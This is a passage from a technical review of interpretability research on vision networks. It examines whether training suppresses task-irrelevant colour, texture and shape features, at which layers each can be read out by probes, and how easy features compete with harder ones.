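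Hermann and Lampinen conclude that networks actively suppress the features they do not use. The evidence for active suppression is weaker than the evidence that these features become harder to read, because trained AlexNet layers pass on less of their input in general than random ones do. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* tested which aspects of the trained weights matter by copying each one separately into random layers. Copying the singular vectors, which are the directions that a layer reads from its input and writes to its output, increased the recoverable share of the input in 11 of 13 models. Copying the singular values, which determine how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, tended to reduce it. One interpretation is that trained layers pick out informative directions but amplify a few of them far more than the rest. A non-target feature that lies along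 a weakly amplified direction would then become harder to read even if training did not suppress that feature in particular.

### When the loss occurs

A comparison of the start and end of training may also hide a rise and fall in between. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, followed networks throughout training with a measure they call usable information:

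usable information = H(Y) − L

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about a label Y before anyone looks at the activations, and L is the average, over test images, of −log₂ of the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct label, both in bits. The decoder was a small neural network, so it could also find information that a linear probe would miss.

Researchers trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network had to report only whether the class number was even or odd, a grouping with no visual meaning. Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.32 bits, of which the even-or-odd answer provides 1 bit. Information about the exact class in the last layer first rose, although the task did not require it. From about the hundredth pass through the data, it fell until only the 1 bit remained.

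The fall occurred only with batches of 128 images or fewer, and it disappeared when Kleinman and colleagues reduced the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 groups, the network ended with little surplus information but showed no clear rise and fall. How much a network suppresses may therefore depend on its optimiser as well as its architecture and images, but Hermann and Lampinen used only one learning rate and one batch size for their image networks.

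The starting weights also affected which information remained after training. In another task, small fully connected networks received the proportions of red and green in a checkerboard and the colours of a left and a right target. They had to choose the target that matched the checkerboard's main colour. This requires colour information, but the answer is only "left" or "right". After training from random weights, the last layer of the smallest network held 1 bit about direction and almost none about colour. When the same network was first trained to report the colour and then switched to the original task, it kept some of the colour information. A random AlexNet similarly starts with a good deal of information about all three Trifeature features, which may be one reason the non-target features can still be decoded above chance after training.

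### A second feature that is partly reliable

In the experiments so far, the non-target features were useless for the task. Hermann and Lampinen also made Trifeature sets in which a second feature was correlated with the target. They paired each value of one feature with a value of the other, such as triangles with red and trapezoids with orange, and varied how often the pairing held. At a probability of 0.5, half of the triangles were red and the rest had other colours. The target still predicted the label perfectly. Each training set had 4,900 images, and the probability ranged from 0.1, which the experimenters treated as no correlation, to 0.9. (At 1.0 the two features are equally reliable, which is a different problem.)

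They expected the second feature to become more decodable as its correlation with the target increased. Instead, its decodability generally stayed at or below the untrained level, and it was suppressed by roughly the same amount across most of the range of correlations. It was slightly enhanced only at a correlation of 0.9. The pattern was similar when shape was paired with colour or with texture, and in the post-pool layer of ResNet-50.

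We would expect the flat part of the curve if the network has fully learned the target. The target determines the label, so the second feature adds no information, whether it matches the label 50% or 80% of the time. The enhancement at 0.9 needs another explanation, because the second feature is redundant there too. The probes cannot have produced it by reading the target instead of the second feature, since the two were uncorrelated in the images used for probing. The enhancement may arise early in training. Before the network has learned the target well, a feature that matches the label 90% of the time reduces the training error almost as much as the target would. The network may therefore learn to represent both, and later training may do little to remove the less reliable one. Probing the networks at intervals during training would test this.

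A feature that predicted the label correctly 80% of the time was represented about as poorly as an irrelevant one. These results suggest that a network does not represent features in proportion to how well they predict the label.

### Irrelevant properties that become easier to read

Hermann and Lampinen acknowledge a tension with earlier research, in which properties irrelevant to the task could be decoded from networks trained on natural images. In one such study, from 2016, researchers recorded from the visual system of macaque monkeys and reported that an object's position, size and pose were easier to read from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, than from earlier stages. Their test images showed 64 objects at random positions, sizes and angles against photographs of unrelated scenes. In a hierarchical neural network trained only to categorise photographs,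 they likewise found that the top hidden layer gave the best results for every property they tested, including those irrelevant to category.

Not all later research agrees about the last layers. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* describes a companion study of 14 convolutional networks. The representation of properties other than an object's identity first became much stronger in these networks, then weakened in the later layers, whereas in the human visual system it weakened along the whole pathway.

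Different baselines explain some of the conflict. The macaque researchers compared different layers of a trained network, while Hermann and Lampinen compared the same layer before and after training. So position could be easier to read in a trained network's last layer than in its first, but still harder to read there than in an untrained network's last layer.

But training can also make non-target features easier to read than they are in an untrained network. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a 3D graphics engine to create 1.3 million images of objects from 117 categories, with each object in a random position and pose against a random background. They trained 18-layer residual networks to estimate only an object's distance, its position in the image or its rotation. Linear classifiers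 could usually predict the object's category much better from these networks than from untrained ones. In the early and middle layers, they predicted it about as well as they did from networks trained on category.

Xie and colleagues then tested whether the variety in the training images was responsible. They trained more networks on the same number of images, but with objects from only one category. Category was less decodable from the intermediate layers of these networks than from those of networks trained on all 117 categories. Likewise, position became more decodable from the intermediate layers when objects appeared all over the image instead of always in the centre, even in networks trained on category. In these category-trained networks, however, position became less decodable from the last two layers, the average pooling and the output.

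The graphics engine's images are synthetic, so synthetic training images alone cannot explain the suppression. The choice of layer to probe explains only part of the difference. The fall in the category-trained networks occurred at the very end, where Hermann and Lampinen placed their probes in ResNet-50, but they also found suppression at AlexNet's pool3, which still has a spatial grid and lies below all three fully connected layers.

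A more important difference may be how much can be read from the untrained network. A Trifeature object is a single shape in a single colour, and all three of its features can be read from a network with random weights. Training can hardly improve on that, and for colour it can only leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it. An object's category is hard to read from random weights when the background is cluttered, so training can help far more. Layers that learn to separate objects from backgrounds for one purpose, such as estimating distance, may also make many other properties of the object easier to read.

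The tasks also differ. Naming the colour of a Trifeature object requires no information about its shape, and networks that ignore shape do better on the validation images. Rotation in the 3D images is measured from a standard view of each object, so a network needs some information about what the object is before it can estimate the angle. Xie and colleagues make this point but note that it does not explain why networks trained on position also represented category better when the categories varied. The length of training may matter as well, because their networks went through 500,000 weight updates, about a hundred times as many as the Trifeature networks. Placing Trifeature objects on photographs, with everything else unchanged, would show how much of the suppression depends on the plain images.

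## At which layers can colour, texture and shape be read out of a network trained on natural images?

Most convolutional networks are trained to name the objects in photographs, and colour, texture and shape all help with this task. These networks represent colour and simple local patterns from the first layer, and traces of both persist into the last. Texture categories such as "woven" are easier to read from deeper layers. The depth at which shape can be read depends on the method. From the early convolutional layers of AlexNet onwards, a probe that uses the whole layer can distinguish shapes, but a classifier that uses a small patch to predict whether a pixel belongs to an object does poorly until the fourth of ResNet-50's five stages.

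### What single units respond to

Much of the evidence about layers comes from single units rather than from probes. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every convolutional unit in several networks with a labelled image collection called Broden. Its labels cover 11 colours, 47 textures, 32 materials, 234 parts of objects, 584 objects and 468 scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the researchers found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the unit's feature map to the size of the image, marked the region M where the unit was above that level, and compared it with the region L that carried a given label:

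IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

This ratio is called intersection over union. The researchers summed the areas over all the images before dividing. A unit counted as a detector if its highest ratio exceeded 0.04, and the researchers gave it the label with that ratio.

In AlexNet, colour and texture labels dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors for objects and their parts emerged in the fifth. This fits the old hierarchy, but the counts are an imperfect guide to where a feature can be read. Each unit is given only its best label, so one that responds to red flowers may be counted as a flower detector and not as a colour detector. Broden has no labels for shape. The labels also fit the lower layers less well. When people looked at the image patches that most activated a unit, they accepted the automatic label for 37% of the interpretable units in the first layer and 71% in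 the fifth. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found that the labels were less descriptive for textures too.

A more basic problem is that a linear probe does not need a feature to have its own unit. Bau and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying the 256 activations of AlexNet's fifth layer by a random rotation matrix Q, which mixes all the units together. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A linear probe would not have noticed, because a rotation preserves every weighted sum:

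w · h = (Qw) · (Qh)

If a rotation Q is applied to a layer's activations h, a linear probe with weights Qw gives the same outputs on Qh as a probe with weights w gives on h. Weight decay penalises both probes equally, because w and Qw have the same length. Detector counts therefore describe how a layer distributes a feature over its units, and a probe may still read colour perfectly from a layer with few colour detectors.

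### Colour

Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, measured colour in VGG-M, an ImageNet network with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 image patches that activated it strongly, giving more weight to patches with stronger responses. The average keeps a colour that the patches share but turns greyish if their colours differ. The colour selectivity index is the angle between the main direction in which the averaged patch's colours vary and the black-to-white axis, divided by 90 degrees. It is close to 0 for a grey patch and approaches 1 for a strongly coloured one.

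By this measure, 40% of the units in the first layer were selective for colour, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. But the layers grow from 96 units to 256 and then 512, so the number of colour-selective units rises from about 38 to 77 and then to roughly 100 per layer. A probe that reads a whole layer therefore has more colour-selective units to use in the deeper layers than in the first.

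The form of the colour information changes with depth. *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* found that the early layers of AlexNet separate colour from differences between light and dark, and that units in higher layers respond less to colour on average. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, describe three levels. The earliest units contrast opposite colours, the next ones cover the hue circle more finely, and the deeper ones respond to colour combined with the shape of an object, one of its parts or its surroundings. For example, VGG-M's fourth layer contains a unit for red mushrooms.

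A unit like this makes colour harder to read across different kinds of object. It responds to red when the object is a mushroom but may not respond when it is a car, so a probe for "red" has to combine many units that each cover a few kinds of object. The range of hues may also narrow in later layers. *Color for object recognition* reports that, in three networks, units in early layers preferred a wide spread of hues, while units in late layers preferred hues mainly along an axis from blue to orange. A probe on a late layer might then separate blue from orange more easily than two hues at a similar point along that axis.

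Some colour information remains, though. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* used coloured words as test images and found that the network divided the spectrum into categories. The borders between categories stayed in similar places when the images also had distractors and backgrounds of varying brightness, which prevented the network from relying on brightness instead of hue.

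How much colour selectivity a network retains may depend on the task it was trained on. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) examined the image encoder of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The share of colour-selective units was a little lower than is usual in object-recognition networks, and the paper suggests that units for reading text may have replaced some of them. Its selectivity index measures how much a unit's response drops when colour is removed from the image patches that activate it most. This differs from the index used for VGG-M, so the values are not comparable.

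*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compares colour representation layer by layer, but in vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A transformer divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer. Igali and Shamoi showed 330 standard colours to 11 such models and tested whether colours that people name similarly also produced similar activations. To measure similarity in naming, they used a model of human colour naming with 86 overlapping categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people. In models trained with captions, the agreement started high at the input and declined steadily. Only the two masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, lost none of it towards the output, plausibly because reconstruction requires colour information.

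Igali and Shamoi also fitted linear probes to the final output of each model, using photographs labelled with the colours of the main object and the background. Accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points higher for the object than for the background in the caption-trained models, and 0 to 2 points higher in the masked autoencoders. The models also differed in training data and size, so the training task may not fully explain why the gap was larger in the caption-trained models.

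There is thus good evidence that colour is available from the first layers. It is less certain that colour becomes less available in later layers, because the studies of convolutional networks measured the preferences of units. A probe could still read out colour at every layer even if the share of colour-selective units falls.

### Texture

For texture, it matters whether the task is to match a surface or to name it. A surface can often be identified from simple local measurements. *FLEX-LBP* (2026) uses local binary patterns, a descriptor that compares neighbouring pixels and counts how often each pattern of lighter and darker occurs. With a linear classifier, two versions of it averaged 87.4% and 89.1% on six texture benchmarks, while the 2,048 pooled activations at the end of ResNet-50 averaged 86.7% with the same type of classifier. ResNet-50's last layer is therefore a good place to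 read texture, but a descriptor that isn't a deep network does as well. An earlier comparison that *FLEX-LBP* cites found that convolutional features were much better when a texture varied across the image or photographic conditions changed, while hand-designed descriptors were better on uniform textures under steady conditions.

Naming a texture requires more, since the same word can describe very different images. The Describable Textures Dataset contains 5,640 photographs from the internet in 47 categories taken from a study of the words people use for textures. "Striped" can apply to a zebra or a shirt, so a probe for it needs activations that respond to stripes of any colour, width or direction.

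*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* trained linear probes to recognise these 47 categories from one early, one middle and one deep layer of four networks. It used 80% of the images for training, about 96 per category, and tested the probes on the rest, where guessing would be right 2.1% of the time. The deep layer gave the highest accuracy in VGG-19, the only convolutional network of the four, and in two vision transformers. In iGPT, a transformer that learned to predict an image pixel by pixel, the middle layer did best. Such a network may form its most abstract description halfway through and then turn it back into pixels.

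The study also made three simplified versions of every photograph and fitted probes to those. Accuracy was higher for the more complex versions, but this is weak evidence about the networks because simplification destroys information. The crudest version is a pattern of black and white squares that keeps only one statistic of the original, such as how often neighbouring squares match, so photographs from many different categories could produce the same pattern. Stronger evidence comes from probes trained on the original photographs, which failed on all the simplified versions, even the most faithful ones, where colours and much of the recognisable content are preserved. These probes had apparently learned cues specific to the photographs.

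A different method gives the same trend in more networks. de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, examined five layers in each of 12 convolutional networks, among them AlexNet and ResNet-50. They described each image by how strongly every pair of channels was active in the same places:

G_ij = Σₘ F_im × F_jm

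F_im is the activation of channel i at position m. Summing over positions preserves which patterns occur together but discards where they occur. The researchers used these sums, without the labels, to sort the images into 47 clusters, then calculated how much an image's cluster revealed about the category people had assigned it.

The information increased with depth, and in most of the networks the last of the five layers had the most. Even that layer had only about 2.7 of the 5.55 bits (log₂ 47) needed to identify the category, which leaves uncertainty equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely categories. A linear probe trained on the labels might do better, but it could not compute products of activations, so the two methods are not directly comparable. Width may also confound the comparison between layers, because VGG-19 has 64 channels in its first block and 512 in its last,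 so the description grows from 4,096 numbers to more than 262,000.

There is little evidence that late layers do well because they resemble human perception, though the idea is plausible because people chose the categories. de Paolis and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of a network's clusters and its Brain-Score, a standard measure of how well a network predicts brain activity and behaviour in object recognition (r = −0.13 for the average score).

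*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* compared networks with people. In each trial, 51 participants saw three textures for a fifth of a second and picked the odd one out. Two came from one version of the texture images, such as the original photographs, and the third from another. The paper then correlated people's accuracy for each pair of versions with how well a network's activations for one version predicted those for the other. The correlation was 0.66 for VGG-19 and between 0.94 and 0.96 for the three transformers. However, there were four versions and therefore six pairs, so each correlation is based on only six points. If the correlations were independent, even the gap between 0.66 and 0.96 would not be statistically significant. The participants also saw the images in greyscale and cropped to circles, which removed some of the differences between the versions.

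The same study shows more clearly that VGG-19's activations for the different versions are almost unrelated. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction, its activations for one version predicted those for another with a score of about 0.1 at best, while CLIP scored 0.9 or more for the three richer versions. The score is based on which images are closest to each other. VGG-19's late layers evidently contain enough information to name many textures in photographs, but they do not group a photograph with a synthetic copy of the same texture.

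Simple local features also remain in the late layers. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) found units in the top layers of deep convolutional networks that respond to the orientation of a pattern and show no preference for complex objects. A late layer can therefore represent both a category such as "striped" and the direction of the stripes.

### Shape and texture in the same images

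Hermann and colleagues probed for both shape and texture, using the 1,200 cue-conflict images in which the two belong to different categories. They froze AlexNet and ResNet-50 after training on ImageNet, then fitted one linear probe for the 16 shape categories and another for the 16 texture categories. Chance accuracy is 6.25% for each.

The probes on AlexNet's convolutional layers reached 77.9% accuracy for shape and 65.6% for texture. Shape was ahead throughout these layers, although texture became more decodable with depth. In the fully connected layers, shape became less decodable and texture accuracy continued to rise. In ResNet-50, texture was ahead of shape, with 80.9% against 66.2% in the last layer before average pooling. Shape accuracy fell further after the pooling.

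The AlexNet result contradicts the usual summary, in which texture should come first and shape should catch up. But shape had an advantage in how the researchers divided the images. Each shape category has ten source pictures and each texture category has three. For each split, they set aside one source picture of each kind per category, which left 716 images for training and 483 for validation. These sizes imply that an image went into the validation set if either of its sources was among those set aside:

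1/10 + 1/3 − 1/30 = 40%

Hermann and colleagues describe these splits for networks that they trained on the images, and the probes probably used the same splits. If so, about three quarters of the validation images had an outline that also appeared, with another texture, in the probe's training images, but only about one sixth had a texture picture that appeared there. The shape probe could therefore often succeed by recognising the same picture of a cat in the same place, while the texture probe usually had to recognise elephant skin from a new photograph after training on only two others.

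This also suggests how a probe could read shape from an early layer whose units each depend on only a few pixels. The probe has a separate weight for every position, so it can compare the whole grid with a rough template of each familiar outline. The advantage does not explain everything, since texture still came out ahead of shape in ResNet-50 with the same split. It also does not affect comparisons between layers for the same feature, so it does not explain why shape becomes harder to read within AlexNet's fully connected layers.

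Narrow layers probably don't explain this, because an ImageNet AlexNet normally keeps the full width that Hermann and Lampinen reduced. A general loss of information should also have made texture harder to read, but texture became easier to read. The fully connected layers seem to reorganise the activations in favour of texture, at least for these images.

Hermann and colleagues probed networks trained on central crops, which may also have made shape easier to decode than it would be in networks with the usual training. ImageNet networks normally train on random crops, which can contain as little as 8% of a picture and often cut off most of an object's outline. In a separate test of how the networks classified the cue-conflict images, training on central crops raised the shape bias from 28.2% to 37.5% in AlexNet and from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50.

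A nearest-neighbour test on the same layers requires no fitted weights. It labels each image according to the five images with the closest activations. For AlexNet's pool3, the label matched only the shape for 10.2% of images, only the texture for 12.6%, both for 1.4% and neither for the remaining three quarters. For the penultimate layer of a slightly different ResNet-50, it matched only the shape for 4.3% and only the texture for 60.5%. Texture thus accounts for much of the similarity between activations in the ResNet-50 layer, while neither feature dominates in AlexNet's pool3.

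Shape scored 77.9% with a linear probe on pool3 but only about 12% with nearest neighbours, which suggests that it occupies directions that contribute little to the overall distance between images. The probe can amplify those directions, but the nearest-neighbour method uses the distances as they are. The nearest-neighbour test also excluded images made from the same source pictures as the query image, so it could not benefit from familiar outlines, which probably explains part of the gap.

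### The share of units for shape

Islam and colleagues approached the same question without category labels. They took photographs of single objects from PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 object categories, and used style transfer to render each one in five textures. Two renderings of the same photograph share a shape, and two photographs of different categories in the same texture share a texture. If a unit encodes shape, its activations for the two images of a shape pair should rise and fall together across many such pairs. The researchers measured this with the correlation coefficient ρ, which sets a lower bound on the mutual information between the two activations if each has a Gaussian distribution:

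mutual information ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

They added up the results over all the units in a layer to get one score for shape and one for texture. A softmax then turned these scores, together with a baseline score for everything else, into shares of the layer:

share of shape = exp(s_shape) / [exp(s_shape) + exp(s_texture) + exp(s_baseline)]

Multiplying the shares by the number of channels gives an estimated number of units. For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the results were as follows:

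| Stage | Channels | Shape share | Texture share | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 8 | 27 |
| 2 | 256 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 36 | 103 |
| 3 | 512 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 75 | 202 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 157 | 388 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 349 | 692 |

Islam and colleagues conclude that most shape units are in the last stage, but this is mostly a result of that stage's size. Stage 5 has 56% of the shape units, 52% of all the channels and 49% of the texture units. The share of each stage's channels that are shape units rises by only 4.5 percentage points over the whole network.

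Even that rise comes partly from the softmax, which can increase one feature's share when another's score falls. If shape's score had stayed at its stage 1 level relative to the baseline and only texture's had fallen, shape's share would still have risen to about 14.1%. The decline in texture alone can therefore account for roughly a third of the increase.

The shares are also not counts of units that respond to shape. According to the paper, the baseline score is the number of units. With 2,048 units, the published shares would then require average correlations above 0.999 for both features, which is implausible, so the calculation must have rescaled the scores. Any softmax also gives a positive share to a feature with a score of zero. For example, if the scores were averages over units and the baseline were 1, a layer with no correlation for either feature would still have a share of 21%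 for each. A control in the paper also suggests that the shares are not unit counts, because a BagNet whose units each depend on a patch 9 pixels wide has a shape share of 13.5% in its last stage, not far below ResNet-50's 17.0%.

Comparisons between networks and layers are more informative than the shares themselves. Islam and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on Stylized ImageNet, in which style transfer replaces the original textures, so texture no longer helps with the task. The shape share rose to 26.2% in the last stage, but stayed at 12.5% in the first and was almost unchanged in the third, at 14.8%. Rewarding a network for using shape thus mainly changes its late stages.

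In AlexNet, the shape share rises from 17.0% in the first convolutional layer to 21.7% at pool3, then falls to 18.0% at fc7. Hermann and colleagues' probes show the same decline in the fully connected layers, although the two methods have little in common. In the convolutional layers, however, the texture share falls from 35.0% to 23.8% while the texture probes become more accurate. These trends are compatible because a probe can ignore units that do not help it. A layer may have fewer units that track texture but represent the differences between texture categories more clearly.

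### Silhouettes and labelled objects

The same researchers also tested whether a network's activations reveal exactly where an object is. They froze ResNet-50 and trained a small read-out on one stage at a time to label every pixel of a photograph. In the first task, the read-out had to separate objects from background, in effect drawing their silhouettes. In the second, it also had to name the category at each pixel. The simplest read-out was a single 3 × 3 convolution, which is a linear probe applied at each position.

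The score is the intersection over union, averaged over the classes. In the first task, a read-out can score well above zero without finding any objects. If background covers three quarters of the pixels, labelling every pixel as background scores 75% for background and 0% for objects, a mean of 37.5%. In the second task, which has 20 categories plus background, the same answer scores 3.6%.

The table gives the percentage scores for a one-layer read-out and the width of the patch each decision can depend on. The widths come from the receptive-field formula, applied to the version of ResNet-50 whose last stage has a receptive field of 483 pixels.

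| Stage read | Patch width (pixels) | Silhouettes | Labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 44.7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 43 | 52.7 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 115 | 59.6 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 323 | 70.8 | 33.9 |
| 5 | 547 | 70.6 | 50.9 |
| 5, untrained network | 547 | 48.0 | 6.1 |

Islam and colleagues call the amount of shape information in the first three stages surprising, but the baseline does not support this for the first stage. Its score of 44.7 is lower than the 48.0 from the last stage of a network with random weights. Stages 2 and 3 score above 48.0, but the proper comparison would be with the early stages of an untrained network, and the paper gives no scores for those. The baseline also depends on the read-out. When the read-out had three convolutional layers instead of one, the untrained network reached 58.0 for silhouettes, so much of that score must come from what the read-out learned.

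The width of the patch explains much of the difference between these results and those of Hermann and colleagues, whose probe could combine evidence from the entire grid. The one-layer read-out at stage 1 must classify a pixel as part of an object or not from a patch 11 pixels wide. An object's outline doesn't fit in a patch that small, so any success must come from local appearance, such as the difference between fur and sky. A low score at an early stage therefore shows that individual patches do not reveal the silhouette, but the layer as a whole may still contain it.

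Two further tests suggest that the read-outs rely on appearance even in the last stage. When Islam and colleagues tested the read-outs on photographs with replaced textures, the ImageNet network scored 45.7 for silhouettes and 8.5 for labelled objects, about as low as the untrained network on ordinary photographs. A network trained on Stylized ImageNet scored 60.3 and 26.4. In the second test, switching off the 100 units that ranked highest for shape in the last stage of the ImageNet network lowered the silhouette score from 70.6 to 68.8. Switching off 100 units associated with neither shape nor texture lowered it slightly more, to 68.3. The units that the correlation method identifies as shape units are therefore not especially important for silhouettes in this network.

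*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in transformers. It fitted probes to distinguish an object from its background. On natural images, even probes on early layers gave useful predictions. On artificial images that isolate general cues to shape, such as whether a contour is convex, the early-layer probes performed at about chance. These probes had apparently learned properties that accompany objects in photographs rather than the cues that define them.

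A read-out that combined stages 2 to 5 of ResNet-50 scored 77.3 for silhouettes, nearly seven points more than one that used stage 5 alone. The last stage has the coarsest grid, so the earlier ones may supply the exact position of the borders.

The scores for labelled objects are close to the untrained level in the first two stages, rise to 10.9 in the third, and then jump to 33.9 in the fourth and 50.9 in the fifth, whereas the scores for silhouettes improve gradually and level off at the fourth. Much of the information that becomes readable between the fourth and fifth stages is therefore about the object's category. Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated shape from category by using images in which objects of the same category differ in shape and objects of different categories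 look alike. In every network they tested, category information was independent of shape and peaked in the final fully connected layer.

The claim that shape appears late is thus well supported if "shape" means the kind of object an outline belongs to. It also holds, with less certainty, for silhouettes when a read-out can use only one small neighbourhood of the grid at a time. It fails for the shape categories that a linear probe can read from a whole layer of AlexNet, where the probe reads shape more accurately than texture from the start and its accuracy for shape declines only in the fully connected layers. The question remains open for ResNet-50 because Hermann and colleagues probed only its last layer, before and after pooling. Fitting whole-layer probes to all five stages, and testing them only on outlines they had never seen, would settle it.

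## Do easy features push out harder ones?

Easy features sometimes push out harder ones. When two features predict the label equally well, convolutional networks come to represent one of them much more clearly, and the other can become harder to decode from the activations than it was before training. Evidence for the claim that an easy feature can displace a more reliable one comes mainly from small fully connected networks that did not process images. In many other cases, the harder feature can still be decoded, but the network's outputs hardly depend on it.

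### Two equally reliable features

In the Trifeature sets with a partly reliable second feature, the two features matched in at most 90% of the images. Hermann and Lampinen also made sets in which the two features always matched. If every triangle is red and every trapezoid is orange, a network can learn the labels from shape or colour alone. One set paired shape with colour and another paired shape with texture. In each set, the remaining feature was irrelevant to the label. The images used for the probes again had no such pairing.

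When two features each predicted every label correctly, one was always much more decodable than the other in both AlexNet and ResNet-50. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape was more decodable than texture. *Supplementary Material for "What shapes feature representations?"* shows layer by layer that training sometimes made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it was in the untrained network. This happened to shape, when paired with colour, at AlexNet's pool3 and fc6 and in ResNet-50's post-pool layer. It happened to texture, when paired with shape, at pool3.

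Hermann and Lampinen point out that the winning feature in each pair was the one easier to decode from untrained networks, where the order was colour, shape, texture. This rule is plausible, but they tested only two pairs, which would both match any given ranking by chance one time in four.

The results for partly reliable features suggest that exceptions matter a great deal. Training with such features always enhanced the target feature, even when the other feature matched it in 90% of the images. But when colour matched shape in every image, shape fell below its untrained level in two layers of AlexNet and one of ResNet-50. In the 90% set, colour and shape were mismatched in about 490 of the 4,900 images.

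### An easy feature that is less reliable

To test how two features compete when neither predicts the label perfectly, Hermann and Lampinen used lists of 32 bits instead of images. The first 16 bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 carried a hard one, the XOR of two of the bits, which no linear rule can compute. For each example, the researchers chose a label. Then, separately for each half, they flipped the label with a set probability and drew 16 bits at random from the patterns that matched the result. The hard feature matched the original label 90% of the time, and the easy feature matched it 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset.

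The network had five fully connected layers and no convolutions. Its four hidden layers had 256, 128, 64 and 64 units, and its inputs had no spatial arrangement. The experimenters trained it on 256 examples, then tested which feature it relied on by using new examples in which only one of the two features was related to the label.

When the easy feature had low predictivity, the network relied on the hard one. But at a predictivity of 0.8 it already relied more on the easy feature, even though the hard one was still more reliable. This lowers accuracy, because the two features' errors are independent and the best rule is therefore to follow the hard feature whenever they disagree. That rule is right 90% of the time, while a network that follows the easy feature is right 80% of the time.

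The training set contained enough evidence to identify the better rule. The 16 bits form 120 pairs. The XOR of an irrelevant pair matches about half of 256 labels, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so the best irrelevant pair would match just under 60% by chance, while the correct pair matches about 90%. Gradient descent did not find the correct pair, although an exhaustive search would have found it immediately.

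In a run where the easy feature had a predictivity of 0.65, a probe could decode it with about 75% accuracy before training, while accuracy on the hard feature was at chance. The easy feature became more decodable early in training, then less so as the network learned the hard one. Even though the easy feature was only weakly predictive, accuracy on the hard feature ended below 80%.

Probes on the last hidden layer could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless, but could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Hermann and Lampinen also fitted decoders with a 64-unit hidden layer to a larger set of 2,048 examples, and these did only slightly better than linear decoders.

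### Absent, faint or unused

A "suppressed" feature can be absent, faint or unused. It is absent from a layer if no decoder, however flexible, can recover it. It is faint if the layer contains it but it accounts for little of the variation in the activations. It is unused if a probe can recover it but the network's answer does not depend on it. Being faint does not imply being unused, or vice versa.

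The hard feature in the bit-vector network comes closest to being absent. Even there, some of its ingredients survived, because a decoder could recover a single input bit with about 80% accuracy when the feature it belonged to was not predictive. If both bits of the XOR can be recovered that well and the errors are independent, an XOR computed from the two guesses is right when both are right or both are wrong:

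0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

That is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, which may be why nonlinear decoders gained so little. The losing features in the image networks were less badly affected. They became harder to decode, but probes could still partly decode them in many cases.

### Features learned perfectly but represented faintly

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, took competition for the label out of the experiment. Their networks had a separate output for each feature, so they had to learn all of them. The researchers then measured how much of a layer's variance each feature explained:

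R² = 1 − (mean of ‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖²) / (mean of ‖φ(x)‖²)

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for input x with the average subtracted, f(x) is the value of the feature, and W gives the best linear prediction of the activations from that value. A probe instead predicts the feature from the activations.

This work is the source of the earlier example, in which a network learned a linear and a nonlinear feature perfectly, but the linear one accounted for about ten times as much variance. If both features are binary and balanced, a tenfold difference in variance means that the average activations for the linear feature's two values are √10 (about 3.2) times as far apart as those for the nonlinear feature's.

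Learning order explains part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature first, and the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network learned the hard one. When the researchers trained the hard feature to completion before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. When the researchers counted every pattern of the relevant input bits as part of the hard feature and trained that feature first, the gap disappeared.

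Faint features still affected the network's answers. Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction for one feature and could reverse the network's answer about it without changing the answer about the other. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift. But when they kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the easy feature could still be read perfectly, while the hard one was at chance and needed at least four directions.

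In the image experiments, the easiest feature did not always explain the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues trained convolutional networks to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object at the same time. Networks with and without residual connections all learned colour fastest and shape slowest. At the final pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in networks without residual connections, but shape explained the most in ResNets. The researchers suggest that residual connections may favour features spread over a large area.

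The shape advantage in ResNets reversed in another task, where each image contained three objects and the networks had to classify one and determine whether the other two matched. Both architectures represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. The reversal may have come partly from having two possible answers for each feature instead of many, and partly from having more objects in the image. So in convolutional networks, a feature that is easy to learn does not necessarily account for a large share of the variance.

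### What faint features do to comparisons between networks

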